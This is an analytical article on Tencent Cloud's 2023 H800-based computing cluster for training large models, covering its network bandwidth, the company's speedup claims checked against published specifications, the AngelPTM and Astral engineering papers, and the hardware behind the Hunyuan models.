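# Tencent Cloud's 2023 H800 Cluster for Training Large Models

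## What Tencent announced in April 2023

On 14 April 2023 Tencent Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese internet company Tencent, announced a new generation of its High-Performance Computing Cluster (HCC). HCC customers rent servers full of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, and Tencent connects the servers with a fast network so that they can work on one job. Tencent presented the new generation as a cluster for training large AI models. It used the H800, a GPU that the American company NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. ChatGPT was then less than five months old, and Chinese companies were rushing to develop similar products, as Lv reported in *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push* (2023). Six months after the announcement, the United States barred further exports of the H800 to China.

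### Why one model needs many GPUs

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Tencent said that its Hunyuan model had reached a trillion parameters in October 2022. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, a trillion parameters take up about 2,000 gigabytes. A server holds eight H800s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so the parameters alone would fill the GPU memory of more than three servers. Training also needs a good deal of memory for other data, and even a model that fits on one server may take far too long to train there. Jiemian News' *Tencent launches new HCC* gives the same reason for the product, that a single server is not enough at a trillion parameters and companies have to link many.

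Training proceeds in a long series of nearly identical steps. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and takes a different slice of the training text. It computes the model's predictions for that slice, measures the error, and works backwards to find how each parameter should change. These corrections differ from one GPU to the next, so the GPUs exchange and average them, and every GPU applies the same average to keep the copies identical. The next step can't begin until all of them have finished. If 999 GPUs finish in one second and the last one takes 1.2 seconds, the step takes 1.2 seconds for all thousand. If a model is too large for one GPU, engineers have to split it across several, which must then pass intermediate results to each other in the middle of a step as well as at the end.

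Software can hide some of the exchange by sending one part of the results while the GPU is still computing another. Engineers call the remaining time, when GPUs wait for data, exposed communication. It limits what a customer gains from adding GPUs. Suppose a step takes 0.9 seconds of computing and 0.1 seconds of waiting. Doubling the number of GPUs can cut the computing to 0.45 seconds, but if the waiting stays at 0.1 seconds, the step takes 0.55 seconds and runs only about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the number again makes the step about 3.1 times as fast as it was originally, with four times the GPUs. Tencent made this argument at the launch. BestHub's *Tencent Cloud's Next-Generation HCC High-Performance Computing Cluster for Large Model Training*, a summary of an article from Tencent Cloud's developer account, says that computing power does not grow linearly with the number of GPUs unless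 storage, network and software improve too.

The GPUs exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink inside a server and by remote direct memory access (RDMA) between servers. RDMA lets one server read or write another's memory without involving the other's processor, which avoids most of the delay of ordinary networking. Tencent runs it over Ethernet, using the RoCEv2 standard. Tencent Cloud's *Instance Specifications* lists 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink for the H800 and 3.2 terabits per second of RDMA for each server. The RDMA figure equals 400 gigabytes per second, but eight GPUs share it, so each gets 50. NVIDIA's NVLink figure adds together traffic in both directions, while network speeds normally count only one, so the comparable NVLink speed is 200 gigabytes per second. A GPU can therefore send data to another GPU in the same server about four times as fast as to one in a different server.

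Software also affects how much of that bandwidth a training job gets. Tencent supplies a library for this, TCCL, which extends NVIDIA's open-source library. TCCL spreads traffic over the available routes to avoid congestion and keeps detours short. According to Tencent Cloud's installation guide, *GPU 型实例安装 TCCL 说明*, it should raise bandwidth use by about 50% over NVIDIA's library when training large models.

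### The H800

The H800 is a version of the H100, NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPU at the time, with slower links between GPUs so that NVIDIA could legally export it to China. In March 2023 an NVIDIA spokesman said that the cloud units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to the Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. NVIDIA would not say how the two chips differed, but a Chinese industry source told Reuters that the H800 transferred data between chips at about half the H100's rate, according to TelecomLead's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

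Tencent's specifications support the source, since 400 gigabytes per second is a little under half of the H100's 900. The Decoder's *Tencent Cloud launches Chinese language model service* gives 300 because it halves 600, the NVLink speed of the older A100. The H800 matches the H100 in BF16 arithmetic, at 989 trillion operations per second. The reduction slows the link inside the server but doesn't affect the network between servers, which Tencent designs itself.

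### The announcement item by item

Tencent published the statement on WeChat, its messaging service, and also held a press conference. The fullest account of the statement is *面向大模型訓練,騰訊發佈超強算力集羣,性能提升三倍!*, a notice that the Hong Kong brokerage uSMART issued the same day.

The servers are Tencent's own Xingxinghai model, called StarLake or Star Lake in English-language reports. Huanqiu (2019) reported that Tencent Cloud introduced its first server designed for cloud use under that name in October 2019. The 2023 version is 6U (about 27 centimetres) high, which Tencent said let a rack hold 30% more servers than the industry could otherwise support.

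The H800 drew the most attention in the press. Fudzilla's *Tencent launches supercomputing cluster* called the cluster the first in China to have the chip, and The Decoder later wrote that Tencent was the first Chinese company to open an H800 cluster. uSMART introduced the claim to be first with "public information shows" and did not attribute it to Tencent. Tencent itself claimed that its tests showed this was the most powerful cluster for large models in the country. NVIDIA had already named Alibaba and Baidu as users of the chip, so the safest reading of "first" is the first to announce a product.

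Tencent promised "3.2T" of bandwidth between servers over its own Xingmai network, and described this as the highest in the industry. Tencent's specifications give the figure in terabits, up from 1.6 terabits in the previous generation. Lv and BestHub reported it in terabytes, which would be eight times as much. The 3.2 terabits works out at 400 gigabits for each of eight GPUs, the same as in NVIDIA's own DGX H800 server. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) lists eight 400-gigabit connections for each DGX H800 in its cluster. Tencent had therefore matched the best hardware of that generation, using Ethernet, whereas HKUST's machines use InfiniBand, a more specialised type of network.

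Tencent also said that Xingmai could join up to 100,000 GPUs in a single cluster. It repeated the figure two months later when it presented the network as a product, as TechNode's *Tencent Cloud unveils high performance computing network* (2023) reported. The figure is a limit and doesn't show that Tencent ever connected that many GPUs. It may also be too high. Xingmai 2.0, the successor, supports over 100,000 GPUs and doubles the capacity of the 2023 network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent boosts 100000 GPU capable HPC clusters with network optimization*. That would put the original limit nearer 50,000, unless the two statements count different things.

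Storage matters because thousands of servers may request the same batch of training data at once and sit idle until it arrives. Tencent promised that its own file and object storage would deliver terabyte-scale throughput and tens of millions of read and write operations per second. The last component was TACO, a software package that tunes network protocols, the pattern of communication between GPUs, the AI framework and the compilation of the model. Tencent also mentioned its own Zixiao chip, which had entered mass production. Zixiao is for inference (running a finished model), and the company relied on NVIDIA for training.

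Tencent claimed that overall performance had tripled over the previous generation (Lv wrote "four times"), and that a Hunyuan training run already cut from 50 days to 11 would take 4. It also said that Xingmai gave a cluster 20% more computing power than the older network did with the same GPUs.

### What the announcement left out

Neither uSMART's account of the statement nor the press reports of that day say how many H800s Tencent had installed, where the machines were or what they cost. They mention tests, but do not describe the model, the number of GPUs, the software settings or the baseline in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

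Cloud companies often withhold such details, and some of Tencent's omissions have an ordinary commercial explanation. But the number of GPUs is easy to publish. HKUST states that its cluster has 55 servers with eight H800s each, or 440 GPUs, and also describes the memory, storage and network. Readers can use this information to estimate what the university could train, but Tencent's April announcement doesn't include enough detail for a similar estimate.

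Servers with eight H800s sold for around 2 million yuan when they came out, according to a Reuters source cited in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. At that price, 1,000 GPUs would cost about 250 million yuan. The full 100,000 would need 12,500 servers and cost about 25 billion yuan, before any spending on the network or buildings. If Tencent had bought that many, it would have had little reason to describe the 100,000 figure only as a networking limit.

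### One machine or a product line

HCC (Hyper Computing Cluster in the English documentation) is one family among Tencent's rentable cloud servers, according to Tencent Cloud's *Overview*, though most reports wrote of "the cluster" as if Tencent had switched on a particular supercomputer. The product page, Tencent Cloud's *Hyper Computing Cluster*, offers it as a way to avoid the expense and delay of building a supercomputing cluster on one's own premises. Tencent Cloud's *Getting Started* explains how to buy and configure a "first" cluster, so each customer puts together its own cluster from rented servers. Customers can subscribe by the month or year, pay as they go, or use spot instances, according to Tencent Cloud's *Billing Overview*.

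The H800 is the newest named GPU model in a range that also includes the V100, the A100 and the A800, the China version of the A100. Tencent sells H800 servers only to customers it has approved. By August 2024 it offered them in Shanghai, Beijing and Nanjing, according to Tencent Cloud's *Instance Regions*. This partly answers the question of location and shows that not all the H800s were in one place by then.

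Tencent Cloud's *Release Notes* lists the H800 servers as entering beta testing in August 2023, four months after the launch, so the announcement probably did not mark the opening of a finished service. Its entries for April 2023 are for A800 servers, with 1.6 terabits or 800 gigabits of bandwidth. Tencent may well have had H800s running for its own models or for selected customers in the spring, and NVIDIA's statement in March suggests that it had at least some. But the new HCC of April 2023 is best understood as a design for a server, a network and a set of software that Tencent could install in several places and in different quantities. "The cluster" may therefore have had no single size, though there is a single answer to how many H800s Tencent had altogether and how many it could use in one training run.

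Pandaily's *Tencent Cloud Launches New High-Performance Computing Cluster* (2023) reported that Tencent Cloud's scheduling system covered more than 150 million processor cores and provided 16 EFLOPS (16 billion billion arithmetic operations per second) of "intelligent computing power". Both figures refer to Tencent Cloud's whole distributed system, including older hardware, and not to the new cluster.

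The total can't be converted into a number of chips, because Tencent used a mixture of chips without giving the proportions, and Pandaily did not report which number format the total is based on. Reaching 16 EFLOPS in BF16 would take about 16,000 H800s or about 51,000 A800s, which are rated at 312 trillion operations per second in that format. A chip's rated speed typically doubles when the format goes from 16 bits to 8, so the format alone could change the count by a factor of two.

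## What the specifications say about the claimed speedups

Tencent Cloud publishes specifications for both generations of server, so a reader can estimate how much of the claimed threefold gain came from the new GPU and how much from Tencent's own network and software. The catalogue lists the H800 server as HCCPNV5. The closest match in the previous generation is an A800 server, HCCPNV4sne, because BestHub reported that bandwidth per server rose from 1.6T to 3.2T. The table gives arithmetic speed in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second.

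| | A800 server | H800 server | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Peak BF16 arithmetic per GPU | 312 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 3.17 |
| NVLink per GPU | 400 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 1 |
| RDMA network per server | 1.6 Tbps | 3.2 Tbps | 2 |
| RDMA network per GPU | 200 Gbps | 400 Gbps | 2 |
| RDMA network per TFLOPS | 0.64 Gbps | 0.40 Gbps | 0.63 |

Arithmetic improved much more than communication. An H800 does its share of the arithmetic in a training step about three times as fast as an A800, but it exchanges the results only twice as fast with other servers and no faster within its own. Without the new network, the figure in the last row would have fallen to 0.20, so Tencent had good reason to double the bandwidth. Even so, GPUs in an H800 cluster are more likely to have to wait for data than those in an A800 cluster.

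### The threefold claim

The chip alone accounts for nearly all of a threefold gain. If an A800 cluster spends 90% of each step computing and 10% waiting for the network, H800 servers cut the computing time by a factor of 3.17 and the waiting time by a factor of two, to 28.4% and 5% of the original step time. The step then runs 3.0 times as fast, compared with 3.17 times if there were no waiting. This assumes that software reaches the same fraction of peak speed on both chips, which probably overstates the H800's gain, since its memory speed increased less than its arithmetic speed.

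Tencent's statement supports this reading. uSMART's account of it also puts the H800's computing power at three times the A100's, and NVIDIA gives the same ratio for 16-bit arithmetic on the H100. Lv's "four times" probably comes from the Chinese wording, which can mean an increase either to three times or by three times. The specifications fit "to three times" much better.

The gain does not extend to every use Tencent advertised, which included scientific computing as well as AI. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers. Tencent lists 9.7 TFLOPS in that format for the A800 and no figure for the H800. Lenovo Press gives 0.8 TFLOPS for the plug-in card version of the H800. If the version in Tencent's servers has a similar limit, these simulations would run at less than a tenth of the A800's peak speed.

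### Why some reports give 1,979 TFLOPS

BestHub's summary of the launch article lists each GPU at "up to 1979 TFlops", twice the figure in Tencent's specifications. Both numbers are genuine. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOPS for BF16, with the footnote "With sparsity". Sparsity lets the chip skip half of the multiplications when the model's parameters contain zeros in a fixed pattern. According to NVIDIA, this doubles the speed of the units that do most of the calculations, but ordinary training does not produce parameters with that pattern.

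The H100 is also rated at 1,979 TFLOPS in FP8, an 8-bit format, without sparsity, which is half the 3,958 TFLOPS that the data sheet gives for FP8 with sparsity. The H800 appears to share these ratings, since Lenovo Press lists the same BF16 and FP8 speeds for its card version as NVIDIA does for the H100 card. Dividing 1,979 by the A800's 312 gives a ratio of 6.3, but this compares the H800 using sparsity or FP8 with the A800 using neither. For ordinary 16-bit training, the H800's figure is 989 TFLOPS.

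### From 50 days to 11 to 4

Tencent illustrated the gain with its trillion-parameter Hunyuan language model. Training time for the model fell from 50 days to 11 in 2022, before the H800 existed, and Tencent credited that reduction to AngelPTM, its software framework for training large models. Only the further reduction from 11 days to 4 concerns the new cluster, so the cluster does not account for the full 12.5-fold reduction from 50 days to 4. The 4-day figure was also a projection, which uSMART reported in a sentence beginning with "if".

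The projected 4 days is close to what the chip's rating implies. Eleven days divided by 3.17 is 3.5 days, and divided by Tencent's threefold gain it is 3.7. Tencent may have done that division and rounded up. The 4-day figure adds little to the threefold claim, because it could be rounded from anything between 3.5 and 4.5 days, a speedup of 2.4 to 3.1.

*Angel-PTM* (Nie, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail the framework behind the earlier and larger saving. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory for every parameter. Four hold a 16-bit copy of the parameter and the correction computed for it. The other twelve hold a more precise 32-bit copy and two running averages, which the software uses to decide how far to adjust the parameter. A trillion parameters therefore need about 16 terabytes, which would fill 400 of the 40-gigabyte A100s that Tencent was using.

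AngelPTM keeps much of this data in each server's CPU memory. Each server in the paper has 1,024 gigabytes of CPU memory and a total of 320 gigabytes on its eight GPUs. For each layer of the model, the GPU fetches the 16-bit parameters from CPU memory, does the heavy arithmetic and sends the corrections back. The CPU then updates the 32-bit copies, which needs a lot of memory but little arithmetic. AngelPTM also divides the parameters among the GPUs, which collect the missing parts of a layer from one another just before they need them.

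The bottleneck is the link between CPU and GPU, which carries 32 gigabytes per second, compared with 200 between GPUs. A single layer of a model the size of GPT-3 contains blocks of data ranging from about 0.02 to 3,072 megabytes. Existing systems move each block whole, so a large block can't move until the GPU has a large enough free space, leaving the link idle. AngelPTM divides the blocks into 4-megabyte pages, the smallest size that still uses the link's full speed, and can start moving a block as soon as there is room for one page. Because training steps are nearly identical, AngelPTM can record when each block is first and last needed, then schedule transfers while the GPU is doing other work. It uses any spare GPU memory to hold data that would otherwise go back to the CPU.

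These methods let one server train a GPT-style model with 55 billion parameters, while DeepSpeed, Microsoft's widely used training software, could train one with at most 28 billion. With them, AngelPTM also trained up to 70% faster than DeepSpeed and up to 88.9% faster than NVIDIA's Megatron-LM on 8 and 32 GPUs. Its largest speedup over either system was on a single server, where it trained a 27-billion-parameter model 97% faster than DeepSpeed.

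None of those comparisons reaches a factor of two, but the claimed fall in training time from 50 days to 11 is a factor of 4.5. Changes to the model itself probably explain much of the difference. BestHub's *Tencent's HunYuan‑NLP 1T Large‑Scale AI Model*, a summary of an article by Tencent's advertising engineers, credits AngelPTM with a speedup of up to two times. It also says the engineers halved the computation by reusing intermediate results. Together these would make training about four times as fast. The engineers also used a "hot start" and an ordered sequence of training material to reach a good result sooner. If these changes contributed to the claimed fall, Tencent's statement credited the framework with savings that came partly from the design of the model and its training.

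### What the training times leave out

Tencent said it used the same dataset for the 50-day and 11-day runs, but the accounts of its statement do not give the dataset's size in tokens, the number and type of GPUs, or the number format. Each of these could change the result. For example, if Tencent used twice as many GPUs for the shorter run, that alone could have cut the time from 50 days to about 25.

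Memory requirements give only a rough lower limit on the number of GPUs. According to BestHub's *Optimizing Large-Scale Model Training with Tencent's AngelPTM and ZeRO-Cache*, AngelPTM can fit a trillion-parameter model on 20 servers with eight 40-gigabyte A100s each. That is plausible, since 20 servers of the kind in the paper have about 27 terabytes of CPU and GPU memory combined, and the model needs 16. But a model that fits on 160 GPUs may be trained on many more. Eleven days of training is 1,760 GPU-days on 160 GPUs and 17,600 on 1,600. Nie and colleagues wrote that large training jobs at Tencent took hundreds or even thousands of GPUs.

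The speedup also depends on whether the baseline used A100s or A800s. Tencent's A100 servers have 600 gigabytes per second of NVLink, so a move to H800s would have slowed the links inside each server by a third. It would also have doubled each GPU's memory, so AngelPTM would have had less data to send to the CPU. Nie and colleagues found that GPUs in Tencent's A100 servers were idle for about 10% of each step when AngelPTM used CPU memory. If the H800's link to the CPU, like the H100's, is twice as fast as the A100's, the same calculation as before gives a speedup of 3.0 and a training time of 3.7 days. Tencent's 4 days is a reasonable projection on those assumptions, but the company has not published a run that confirms it.

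### Whether the network adds 20%

Tencent said that its 3.2-terabit Xingmai network gave a cluster 20% more computing power than its previous network did. This comparison uses the same GPUs, so the claimed gain is separate from the chip's contribution. A faster network can produce this gain only by reducing exposed communication, the time GPUs spend waiting for data. If waiting takes up a share *s* of each step and doubling the bandwidth halves it, the cluster runs 1/(1 − *s*/2) times as fast. For a 20% gain, GPUs on the older network would have had to spend a third of their time waiting.

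Tencent's figures for its 1.6-terabit network suggest a much smaller share. BestHub's *Tencent Star Network*, a summary of another article from Tencent Cloud's developer account, reports that in tests on GPT-3 and the mixture-of-experts model T5-MoE, the network cut communication from 35% of a step to 3.7%, shortened the step by 32% and raised the cluster's computing power by 48%. These numbers are consistent with each other. If a step originally took 100 seconds, 65 of them were spent computing. Those 65 seconds make up 96.3% of the new step, so it lasts 67.5 seconds, which is 32% shorter and 48% faster.

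Those tests probably used A100s or A800s, which have the same BF16 speed. With H800s on the same 1.6-terabit network, computing would shrink from 96.3 parts to 30.4, while waiting would stay at 3.7 parts, or about 11% of the new step. Doubling the bandwidth would halve the waiting and make the cluster about 6% faster, well short of 20%.

This estimate may understate the gain slightly. Faster transfers might fit entirely into the time when the GPU is busy, which could cut the exposed transfer time by more than half. But even eliminating the exposed time would yield a gain of only 12%.

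Huanqiu's *腾讯云发布AI infra品牌“腾讯云智算”* (2024) reports that in September 2024 Tencent said communication took up 6% of training time in its thousand-GPU clusters, which it called half the industry level. If that figure applies to H800s on a 3.2-terabit network, halving the bandwidth would lengthen each step by about 6%, so the estimated speedup from the faster network is again about 6%.

The 20% figure could still be right if Tencent used a different baseline. Tencent also offered an A800 server with 800 gigabits of bandwidth. If that was the "previous generation" network, the new one had four times the bandwidth, and the estimate rises from 6% to 17%. Tencent may also have counted improvements in TCCL, its communication library. Li Baojia, He Chunzhi and colleagues (2025) found in *星脉网络* that Xingmai with TCCL and centrally planned routes achieved 25% more bandwidth than NVIDIA's library in exchanges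 among many GPUs. That is half the gain Tencent predicts for TCCL in its installation guide. If bandwidth doubled and then rose another 25%, a 20% gain would require 28% of the time to have been spent waiting, rather than 33%.

Some workloads do spend that much time waiting. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts, which often sit on different servers. The GPUs have to exchange data in the middle of a layer and can't easily continue until it arrives. Nie and colleagues found that AngelPTM scaled less well on such a model than on GPT-3 for this reason. The drop to 3.7% in Tencent's tests refers to all-reduce, which averages corrections across GPUs, and may understate the waiting in a mixture-of-experts model. The trillion-parameter Hunyuan model was a mixture-of-experts model with 1,536 experts, so it was an obvious candidate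 for a test in which the network mattered more.

Software can matter as much as network hardware for these models. In 2025, Tencent engineers improved DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for mixture-of-experts communication, and doubled its performance on RoCE networks, the type Tencent uses, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek credits Tencent for major performance boost in open source framework DeepEP* (2025). The engineers had found that the software was underusing dual-port network cards and losing time on control signals from the CPU. A customer running similar software in 2023 might have got much less than the full benefit of 3.2 terabits per second.

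Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, is another candidate. It often uses small batches of data, so the GPUs have little to compute between exchanges. Nie and colleagues reported that fine-tuning made up about 90% of the jobs on Tencent's platform, though each took only hours. A 20% gain is therefore believable for some jobs. But Tencent presented it as a gain for the whole cluster, and its own measurements make such a gain unlikely for a large model without experts.

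### The claims of June 2023

Tencent claimed larger gains when it presented Xingmai as a product in June. According to TechNode, the network was said to raise GPU utilisation by 40%, cut training costs by 30% to 60% and improve communication performance tenfold. Doubling the bandwidth can't explain a tenfold improvement, so Tencent was probably comparing Xingmai with something older than its 1.6-terabit network. The article on that network had already claimed that communication was more than ten times faster.

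The 40% figure makes sense against an older baseline. If GPUs wait for 32% of each step and the wait falls to a tenth of its former length, the cluster runs 40% faster, and Tencent's starting figure in the earlier tests was 35%. The cost claim is harder to justify. A GPU that does 40% more work per hour lowers the cost of a job by 29%, which is about the bottom of Tencent's range. A 60% saving would require two and a half times as much work per hour. Utilisation could rise that much if Tencent meant 40 percentage points, say from 27% to 67%, but that would mean the cluster was very inefficient before the new network.

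Tencent similarly claimed in 2024 that Xingmai 2.0 raised communication efficiency by 60% and training efficiency by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware. If communication took 1/1.6 of its former time, GPUs must have spent 44% of each step waiting for it before the upgrade for training to speed up by 20%. That is hard to reconcile with the 6% Tencent announced the same year, unless the training figure includes other improvements.

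Customers could not have tested most of this in the spring of 2023, because the H800 server did not enter beta testing until August. The A100 server in Tencent Cloud's catalogue has 100 gigabits of RDMA bandwidth. A customer moving from that server to an H800 one got 32 times the network bandwidth, and the gain could have been far larger than 20%.

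## What engineering papers show about scale and Hunyuan

Tencent's 2023 statements gave a maximum cluster size but not the number of GPUs in any actual cluster. The fullest later evidence is *Astral* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Tencent engineers and researchers at four universities, presented in September 2025 at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. *Astral* describes the network, power supply, cooling and fault-finding software in Tencent's data centres for large models. Fifteen of the 24 authors work at Tencent, so the paper is largely an operator's account of its own system.

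### From one server to half a million GPUs

Each Astral server holds eight GPUs, each with its own network card. A card has two ports of 200 gigabits per second, which gives each GPU 400 gigabits per second and the server 3.2 terabits per second, the figure Tencent announced in April 2023. The two ports connect to different switches, so a damaged cable or optical module does not cut the GPU off from the network.

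Each server has eight GPUs, and the GPUs in the same position across servers form a "rail", making eight rails in all. A block has 128 servers, or 1,024 GPUs, with two dedicated switches for each rail. Each switch has one 200-gigabit connection to each of the 128 servers, 25.6 terabits in total, and the same capacity upwards through 64 links of 400 gigabits.

Those 64 links go to 64 different switches in the second tier. Each second-tier switch has 64 ports facing down, enough for one link from each of 64 blocks, so a pod holds 65,536 GPUs. Each second-tier switch serves only one rail, so 8,192 GPUs in the same position can reach one another without using the third tier. The third tier connects the rails and the pods. Its switches have 128 ports, all of which are used by eight pods with 16 groups of second-tier switches each. The design therefore supports at most 524,288 GPUs, which Meng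 and colleagues round to 512K, and would need about 20,000 switches at that size. These limits depend on the number of ports per switch, not on how many GPUs Tencent owned.

### Why GPUs in the same position share switches

Communication software can keep much of the traffic on one rail. If GPU 1 in one server has data for GPU 5 in another, it can pass the data over NVLink to GPU 5 in its own server, which then sends it along the rail that both GPU 5s share. Tencent at first built a second tier that fully interconnected the rails, but found in production that most traffic stayed on a single rail. The extra connections used ports that could have made each rail longer, and worsened congestion.

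Congestion arises because a switch usually chooses between equally good paths with a fixed calculation on the addresses in each packet, regardless of how busy the paths are. Two large transfers can end up on the same link while another is idle, and every additional switch on the route makes this more likely. Tencent's switches report congestion to a central controller, which simulates the same calculation and changes a port number in the packets so that they take a different path. Li Baojia and colleagues reported that Xingmai's route planning and communication library avoided 80% of the congestion that conflicting transfers cause.

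Meng and colleagues compared 1,000 GPUs in a single pod with 1,000 GPUs spread over 32 pods. Spreading them out slowed all-to-all communication, in which every GPU sends data to every other, by 19% to 37%. The design allows at most eight pods, and Tencent had connected only two, so this result probably comes from a simulation or from much smaller pods.

Tencent also keeps full bandwidth at every network tier. Alibaba, ByteDance and Meta save money by giving the top tier less capacity than the GPUs below it could use. In Tencent's tests, reducing that capacity slowed all-to-all communication by up to 52% but training by no more than 3%, because about 85% of the communication overlapped with computation. Dense models slow down little, since most of their traffic stays on one rail, but mixture-of-experts models slow down more.

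A 3% gain seems small for the cost of the extra switches and optical cables, and the rental business may have been the stronger reason for full bandwidth. Customers take and return GPUs at different times, so the free ones are often scattered over several pods. Full bandwidth lets Tencent rent them out with less loss of speed. The 3% gain is also consistent with the earlier estimate that doubling the bandwidth of H800 servers would speed up a model without experts by about 6%, although Tencent's test changed only the top tier.

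### What Tencent ran in production

Deployment began in July 2023, three months after the HCC announcement. Meng and colleagues write that Tencent has since connected 128,000 GPUs in two pods and is extending the data centre towards 512,000. The count probably dates from early 2025, because they say the deployment has lasted more than 18 months and they last consulted their web sources in January 2025.

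The largest training run Meng and colleagues report is much smaller. A Hunyuan mixture-of-experts model on about 8,000 GPUs trained only 0.6% slower than it would have with perfectly proportional scaling. This is good evidence that Tencent could use thousands of GPUs on one job without the network slowing them down. It can't be extended to 128,000 GPUs, because a job on 8,000 fits into eight of a pod's 64 blocks and may never have used the network's top tier. Meng and colleagues also don't give the training speed itself, only how it grows with the number of GPUs, and a cluster can scale almost perfectly while every GPU in it runs far below its peak.

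The paper discloses more about failures. Of those Tencent recorded, 66% stopped a job abruptly, 17% left it hanging without an error message, 13% slowed it down and 4% prevented it from starting. Faulty settings and software on the servers caused 32% of the failures. Network cards, switches, fibre and cabling together caused 48%, customers' own code 14% and GPU hardware only 2%. Meng and colleagues don't give the total number of failures, so these shares don't show how often a large job broke down.

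A training run on about 8,000 GPUs hung, and the failure took 26 hours to resolve. The logs showed nothing unusual. Engineers normally isolate a bad machine by repeatedly halving the number of machines in the job, but this fault disappeared whenever the job became smaller. Several dozen experts therefore replaced and restarted machines in batches, at about an hour per batch, until the job ran. Maintenance records then led them to suspect a recent update of NVIDIA's driver, and NVIDIA confirmed that the version was at fault. If all the GPUs stood idle throughout, more than 200,000 GPU-hours were lost.

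In another incident, a broken connection inside a single server halved the training speed of several customers at once. To avoid losing data, Tencent's network lets an overloaded receiver signal the switch in front of it to pause, and that switch may then have to pause others. The pauses spread from the broken server to unrelated jobs. A third problem came from Tencent's security team, whose routine port scans kept connecting to a port used by the training software and caused daily swings in performance.

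Tencent's monitoring system now compares the progress of all the servers in a job, traces slow transfers through the switches and looks for a physical cause along the route. Locating a fault now takes minutes when a job hangs or stops. A year after the system was introduced, the average time to locate a fault had fallen by a factor of up to 25 for jobs that hang, up to 12 for jobs that stop and nearly five for jobs that slow down.

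### Whether Astral is Xingmai

Astral's network is almost certainly Xingmai, although Meng and colleagues never mention Xingmai, HCC or the H800. Li Baojia and colleagues translate the Chinese name 星脉 as "Astral Network" in their English abstract, and four of their five names also appear on the Astral paper. Astral and Xingmai have the same bandwidth per server, and Astral's deployment started the month after Tencent presented Xingmai as a product. Astral is the broader term, since it also covers power, cooling and monitoring.

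H800s rented through HCC probably sit in Astral data centres. TechNode reported in 2023 that Tencent had built Xingmai on HCC, and HCC's H800 servers have the same network bandwidth as Astral's. The paper doesn't show what share of the 128,000 GPUs these H800s make up.

Meng and colleagues give the NVLink speed inside a server as 400 to 900 gigabytes per second, which suggests a mixture of chips. The lower figure matches the A800 and H800, and the upper one matches the H100 and the H20, the H800's successor in the Chinese market. They also put a GPU server's power consumption at 8 kilowatts (they write "kWh"), which is plausible for a server with eight H800s if each draws up to 700 watts, as the H100 does.

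The engineers write that they needed such a large network because GPUs supplied to China have much lower arithmetic speed than NVIDIA's more advanced products, so Tencent could stay competitive only by connecting at least half a million "low-tier" GPUs. This describes the H20 much better than the H800, whose weakness is the speed of its links. The engineers seem to have been planning for a supply of weaker chips by the time they wrote the paper.

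### Design capacity and installed GPUs

Tencent and the press have given many different numbers for the size of Tencent's clusters, and most of them are upper limits. Si Xiao, a Tencent vice president, gave two more in *Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice* (2024), an article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' journal. According to Si, Xingmai supports 128,000 GPUs in one cluster, and Tencent's training software supports single jobs at the scale of 10,000 GPUs.

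| What the number describes | GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the 1.6-terabit network | 4,000, extendable to 64,000 | BestHub |
| Limit of the 3.2-terabit network, June 2023 | 100,000 | TechNode |
| Limit of Xingmai 2.0, 2024 | over 100,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Limit of one cluster, September 2024 | 128,000 | Si |
| Limit of the Astral design, 2025 | 512,000 | Meng and colleagues |
| GPUs connected, 2025 | 128,000 | Meng and colleagues |
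| Largest training run reported, 2025 | about 8,000 | Meng and colleagues |

Astral's structure may explain why the limit claimed in 2023 conflicts with the doubling reported for Xingmai 2.0. One pod holds about 64,000 GPUs, the same upper limit BestHub gives for the 1.6-terabit network, and two pods hold about 128,000. If version 2.0 let Tencent join two pods, capacity would have doubled and passed 100,000 GPUs. The 100,000 figure from 2023 would then have been a target, or the limit of a larger network that Tencent had designed but not yet built.

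The figure of 128K connected GPUs also needs some caution, because it equals exactly two full pods and matches the limit that Si had published a year earlier. A company that adds servers gradually would rarely fill exactly two pods, so the figure may have been rounded up, or may count places on the network instead of working GPUs. The paper's wording, "interconnected 128K GPUs", is evidence against the second reading. Taken at face value, this is the best published figure for the GPUs on Tencent's training network, though it covers all types of chip and dates from well after the 2023 launch.

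A single training job can also run across several data centres. Tencent was extending the network to sites hundreds of kilometres apart, with much less bandwidth between sites than within them. Its engineers split a model so that consecutive groups of layers ran at different sites, which keeps traffic between the sites low. Training did not slow down when the long-distance links had an eighth of the bandwidth inside a data centre, and it slowed by 4.6% when they had a thirty-second. Tencent rented out H800s in Shanghai, Nanjing and Beijing, so it could in principle have combined GPUs from more than one city, but Meng and colleagues do not report that it trained a Hunyuan model this way.

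### Which hardware trained Hunyuan

The run on 8,000 GPUs is the strongest published link between Hunyuan and the network behind HCC. It shows that Tencent trained at least one Hunyuan model on Astral, but Meng and colleagues name neither the version nor the GPU. A diagram in Si's article places HCC and Xingmai among the products beneath Hunyuan, but it shows what Tencent sells, not what it used for training.

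The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) states in a footnote that training of the team's closed trillion-parameter model began in November 2023. This model was newer than the one Tencent had used to illustrate its speedups, and it has powered the company's chatbot, Yuanbao, since February 2024. H800 servers had entered beta testing in August 2023, so Tencent could have trained the model on them, but it could equally have used the A800s it already had.

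Hunyuan-Large is an open model with 389 billion parameters. Each token, a word or part of a word, passes through one expert that all tokens share and one of 16 specialised experts, so only 52 billion parameters are active for each token. The developers trained the model on 7 trillion tokens, including nearly 1.5 trillion generated by other models. They describe the data, the model's structure and how they chose its size in detail, but do not give the type or number of GPUs or the training time.

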